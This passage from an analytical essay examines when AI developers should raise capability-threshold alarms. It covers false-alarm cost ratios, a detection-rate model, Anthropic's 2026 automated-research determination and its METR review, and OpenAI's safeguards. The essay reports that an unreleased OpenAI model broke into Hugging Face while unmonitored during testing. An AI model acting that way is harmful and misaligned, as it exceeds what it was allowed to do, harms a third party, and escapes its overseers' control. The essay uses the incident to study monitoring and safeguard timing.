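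AI capability thresholds also need a planned response. The crew on Deepwater Horizon received true alarms but had not been trained to respond to them. A capability threshold with no agreed safeguards could fail in the same way, however sensitive the test. The four-week deadline in METR's template works like the automatic response that the rig lacked.

The air traffic study and the surveys by Lim and colleagues are encouraging for supporters of early alarms, since people kept responding despite many false alarms. Supporters of waiting can cite the tornado deaths and the two laboratory experiments as evidence that false alarms can damage trust, and that the damage may extend to how much people believe a developer who says a model is safe.

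The cost-ratio rule shows roughly how much a false alarm would have to weaken later responses to justify waiting for proof. If a miss does 50 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the trigger is about 2%. If each false alarm also made the response to the next true alarm 10% less effective, it would do another 5 units of harm, and the trigger would rise to 11%. If it made the next response half as effective, the trigger would be 34%. For the trigger to reach 50%, a false alarm would have to eliminate almost the whole response to the next true alarm, or do lasting damage to the response to many later ones.

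None of the field studies found an effect close to that size. Even in Simmons and Sutter's results, the increase in deaths reflects an area's whole history of false warnings, so the effect of any single false warning must be much smaller. But a few AI alarms attract far more attention than a tornado warning in one county, and a government that has acted on a false alarm may be reluctant to act again. The risk of losing credibility is therefore a good reason to require somewhat more evidence before publicly calling on governments to act, but a weak reason to delay safeguards that a developer can add without having to convince anyone else.

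## What late detection costs

A developer that waits for better evidence may protect its credibility, but its models keep improving while it waits. The harm from the delay depends on how far a model gets past a threshold before anyone notices, and on what happens in the meantime. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of that distance in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. Two episodes from 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, give some idea of the consequences.

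### How far a model gets before a test catches it

Bova and colleagues place all levels of danger on a single scale and imagine tests spread along it, with harder tests for higher levels. They assume that a test can miss a level the model has reached but never detects one it hasn't. The developer estimates the model's level as the highest that any test has detected, so the estimate is a lower bound.

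A rate, *r*, measures how well the tests cover each part of the scale, given as the chance of detection per unit. If *r* is 2, a stretch one hundredth of a unit long has about a 2% chance of producing a detection. Bova and colleagues call *r* "test sensitivity", but it is not the share of dangerous models that a test flags.

Suppose that *r* is constant and a model is a distance *d* past the threshold. Divide that distance into *n* equal slices. The tests in each slice have a chance of about *rd* ÷ *n* of detecting the model, so the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *rd* ÷ *n*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As the slices get thinner, this approaches e<sup>−*rd*</sup>. The rest is the chance that at least one test succeeds:

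chance of detecting the crossing = 1 − e<sup>−*r* × *d*</sup>.

With *r* = 2 and a model half a unit past the threshold, the chance is 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or 63%.

| Distance past the threshold | Chance of detection if *r* = 2 | Chance of detection if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 22% |
| 1 | 86% | 39% |
| 2 | 98% | 63% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 92% |

The developer's estimate also trails the model's true level by about 1 ÷ *r* on average, which is half a unit with the better tests and two units with the poorer ones. In an example where danger rises by one unit per period, Bova and colleagues find that the better tests detect the crossing half a period late on average. Tests with a quarter of that detection rate are 1.5 periods late on average when they detect the crossing, and they never detect it just under 10% of the time.

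Detection gets much worse if tests become sparse just above the threshold. In another example, the threshold is at level 5 and *r* falls to 0.1 for levels above 6. The better tests then miss the crossing altogether about 10% of the time, and the poorer ones 40%. If the threshold itself is in the sparsely tested range, both miss it more than 80% of the time. Saturated tests leave a similar gap above the highest level they can measure.

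A developer that puts all its effort into harder tests gets little warning that a model is approaching the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current estimate and tests well above it.

They assume that tests never overstate danger, though they acknowledge real tests might. Under that assumption an extra test can only help, so the model can't show where to set a cut-off or how many false alarms are worth accepting. They also treat the tests' failures as independent. If one flaw affects all the tests, misses will be more common than the formula implies.

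Detecting a crossed threshold quickly also does not help if the developer explains the result away, which Bova and colleagues list among the barriers to good testing. Staff facing a deadline may dismiss the first warnings as false positives and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is hard to monitor because it can depend on the speed of progress across several models. There are two ways to meet it. The company's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or there could be "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy:

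- The company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The normal rate is whichever is faster: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest pace it has actually seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
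- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, as in the earlier example where effective compute grows 81-fold a year instead of ninefold.

Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, according to a simple model in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of the speedup in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that labour has to speed up four to nine times, and nearer ten once the easier ideas have gone.

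In Cotra's model, staff speed up long before overall progress doubles, so their speed could be a useful early warning, but it is hard to measure. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as fast, but that they voted with emoji reactions and METR considered this very loose evidence.

The words "or expect" matter because a measured pace lags behind the current one. Suppose progress suddenly doubles in speed, and a developer measures pace as an average over the previous 12 months. The measured pace will be only 1.25 times the old one after three months and 1.5 times after six. It won't show the full doubling until the faster pace has lasted a year. Averaging over a shorter period would show the change sooner, but would include fewer models, so chance differences between them could set off a false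 alarm.

### Anthropic's reports from February to November

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, but it had surveyed too few people, asked questions that weren't detailed enough, and counted one missing answer as a negative. It had also overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

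METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and there were no public reports that the model had automated any important field. An updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. The absence of an alarm in February was therefore probably correct, but the evidence behind it was too weak to reliably reveal a real crossing of the threshold. METR asked Anthropic for indicators that would show acceleration earlier.

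Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month covered its models as of 15 July. Anthropic told the public that leading indicators showed less than a twofold acceleration.

The private version was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, it gave Anthropic's central estimate as just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly have exceeded 2.

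In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models had posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought that "roughly 2" would have been more informative to the public than "less than 2".

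Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. On 26 October, the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

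The day before, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called the judgement uncertain. In September, METR (2026) had also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. These judgements are compatible with the alarm of 10 November, because a company can expect its next models to double the pace of progress even if its current one hasn't.

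### Was the alarm late?

In October 2026, after eleven weeks with access to internal data, METR also estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The estimates below come from Brinsa and from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They compare the pace since October 2025 with the pace over the previous year and a half.

| Measure | Estimated acceleration | Uncertainty |
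|---|---|---|
| **METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks** | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| **Anthropic's capability index** | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% confidence interval) |
| **The same index, with other reasonable assumptions** | – | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| **The same index, including other developers' models** | 1.4 times | – |

Treating the 95% interval as a rough range of probabilities gives about a 40% chance that the index was rising more than twice as fast as before. Under the cost-ratio rule, that would justify an alarm for anyone who thinks a miss is at least 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The decision depends very little on whether the best estimate is 1.9, 1.97 or 2.05. A developer that waits for it to pass 2 is in effect treating the two errors as about equally bad.

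The comparison period adds to the uncertainty because Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. METR also thought causes other than AI probably played a large role in the initial acceleration. If that faster pace would have lasted several generations without much help from AI, it belongs in the baseline, which would make a doubling harder to reach.

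METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone would then be speeding progress up by about 1.7 times. That is less than 2, but the policy doesn't require AI to account for the entire doubling. As for whether the acceleration will continue, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

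Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The alarm was at least 118 days late if the crossing came by 15 July, and at most a few weeks late if it came in the autumn. If the doubling is still to come, the alarm was early, as the expectation clause is meant to allow.

### What readers could not check

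Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions but not what had been redacted.

The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, but not its estimates for the capability index. They also cover forecasts for future models, which matter most for judging the alarm of 10 November. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

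An alarm based on expectations therefore comes earlier but is harder to check. Someone who suspects a false alarm can't examine the forecast, and neither can someone who thinks the company should have made the same forecast in July. METR provided a partial check, but it worked from records and interviews and didn't test the unreleased models itself. Readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes METR saying.

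Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, one the company concludes has crossed this threshold. The reviewer receives an almost unredacted copy and has about 30 days to publish comments. Because the November determination is based on models the company expects, it may not trigger this rule for any existing model. A developer could close that gap by requiring the review as soon as it expects to cross the threshold.

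### What the delay at Anthropic cost

If the alarm was late, the delay caused no known catastrophe, and METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low. The main loss was time to prepare. If effective compute was growing 81-fold a year, it would have grown about fourfold in 118 days, enough to require a full new round of tests under Anthropic's 2025 policy.

An earlier alarm might also have started some safeguards sooner. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans unusually ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers. These measures matter most when a company's own models do much of its research, because a compromised or misaligned model could then influence its successors.

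It is uncertain how much sooner these measures would have come. Anthropic could work on them before declaring the threshold met, and it was still "evaluating the implications" when it made that declaration. Its commitment to delay development when it has a clear lead would have applied in July only if it had evidence of such a lead then. The pause it began in November doesn't stop its researchers from using new models.

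Outsiders probably lost more. A government that read in August that the acceleration was below a factor of 2 had less reason to hurry than one that knew it might already be above 2. The public version could have avoided this without declaring an alarm by giving the central estimate and its uncertainty, which would have been a graded warning of the kind described earlier.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

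The first sign of trouble at OpenAI was an actual security incident, in which an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had underestimated the model and was not monitoring it.

The August warning that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity came after the break-in, and OpenAI confirmed it on 1 September, before releasing the model.

The warning about Astra therefore came in time to protect the public from misuse, giving OpenAI a few extra weeks to prepare safeguards. This is one of the clearest cases in which a developer gained useful preparation time by acting on a capability it could not rule out and later confirmed.

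OpenAI clearly missed that this model was dangerous enough to need monitoring during tests, but the break-in by itself doesn't prove that OpenAI had missed a Critical model. Its framework reserves that level for models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems. Breaking into one company is serious, but it doesn't establish an ability that general.

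Whether an alarm comes too late depends on when the danger starts. For a model that helps people make weapons, the greatest danger usually starts when outsiders can use or steal the model. A model that can hack may be dangerous as soon as it can reach real systems, even if only the developer's staff are using it. OpenAI's framework applies mainly to deployment, so a developer could follow its timetable and still be too late to prevent an accident during testing.

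The delay in recognising the danger harmed another company and helped disrupt OpenAI's training runs. Some of that disruption was a response to the warning about Astra, and OpenAI might have accepted that part even without the break-in.

Monitoring from the start would have used less computing power than the pause left idle, at least for a while. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a run uses, so ten weeks of it would use as much as the runs themselves do in two weeks, the length of the company's pause in reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI could use idle computers for other work, and monitoring might not have stopped the break-in. But it would have given the company a chance to notice the model's behaviour before it affected anyone else.

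The consequences could have been worse if OpenAI had already released the model. Because it had not, outsiders could not use the model for their own attacks, and the company could still restrict it. If OpenAI had published the weights, it could not have restricted the model or prevented outsiders from using it for attacks.

These two cases are a poor guide to the average harm from a late alarm. They became public because OpenAI had a visible accident and Anthropic let outsiders examine its private figures. A developer that notices late, or never, that its model has crossed a threshold may leave no public record unless something goes wrong.

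### How much notice safeguards need

Detecting a dangerous capability a few weeks late is harmless if the safeguards are ready, but serious if they will take a year to build. Crude safeguards can be put in place almost immediately. Claude Fable 5, for example, launched with a broad block on biology questions, which Anthropic took about two months to narrow. A developer that gets little notice can therefore still protect the public, but with safeguards that also block legitimate users.

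Security takes longer, and the four-week deadline in METR's template is realistic only if most of the work is already done. Protection against the most capable state hackers may be impossible for one company, however much time it has. An alarm a few months earlier would not change that, though it might give governments more time to help.

An extension of the model by Bova and colleagues can show how large a safety buffer must be to give enough notice. Suppose that danger rises by one unit a year and *r* is 2. A developer needs three months to check a positive result and decide what to do, then three more to put safeguards in place. Its tests detect a crossing half a unit late on average, and danger rises another half unit during those six months. The developer therefore has to set the alarm one unit below the dangerous level for the safeguards to arrive on time in the average case.

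Now suppose that progress doubles to two units a year. The tests still detect the crossing half a unit late, but that delay now lasts only three months. The model then advances another full unit during the six months of checking and preparation. The buffer has to grow to 1.5 units, because the model gets that far past the alarm level before the safeguards are ready.

If the developer planned for the average case, the safeguards would still be late 37% of the time. To have them ready 95% of the time, the developer would need a buffer of two units at the slower pace and 2.5 units at the faster one.

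| | One unit of progress a year | Two units a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Buffer for the average case** | 1 unit | 1.5 units |
| **Buffer for safeguards on time in 95% of cases** | 2 units | 2.5 units |
| **The same, if checks and safeguards take two months in total** | 1.7 units | 1.8 units |

As the last row shows, a developer that builds its safeguards in advance, and agrees beforehand who will check a result and how quickly, can use a smaller buffer and so have fewer false alarms, even if its tests are no better. It also loses much less when progress speeds up unexpectedly.
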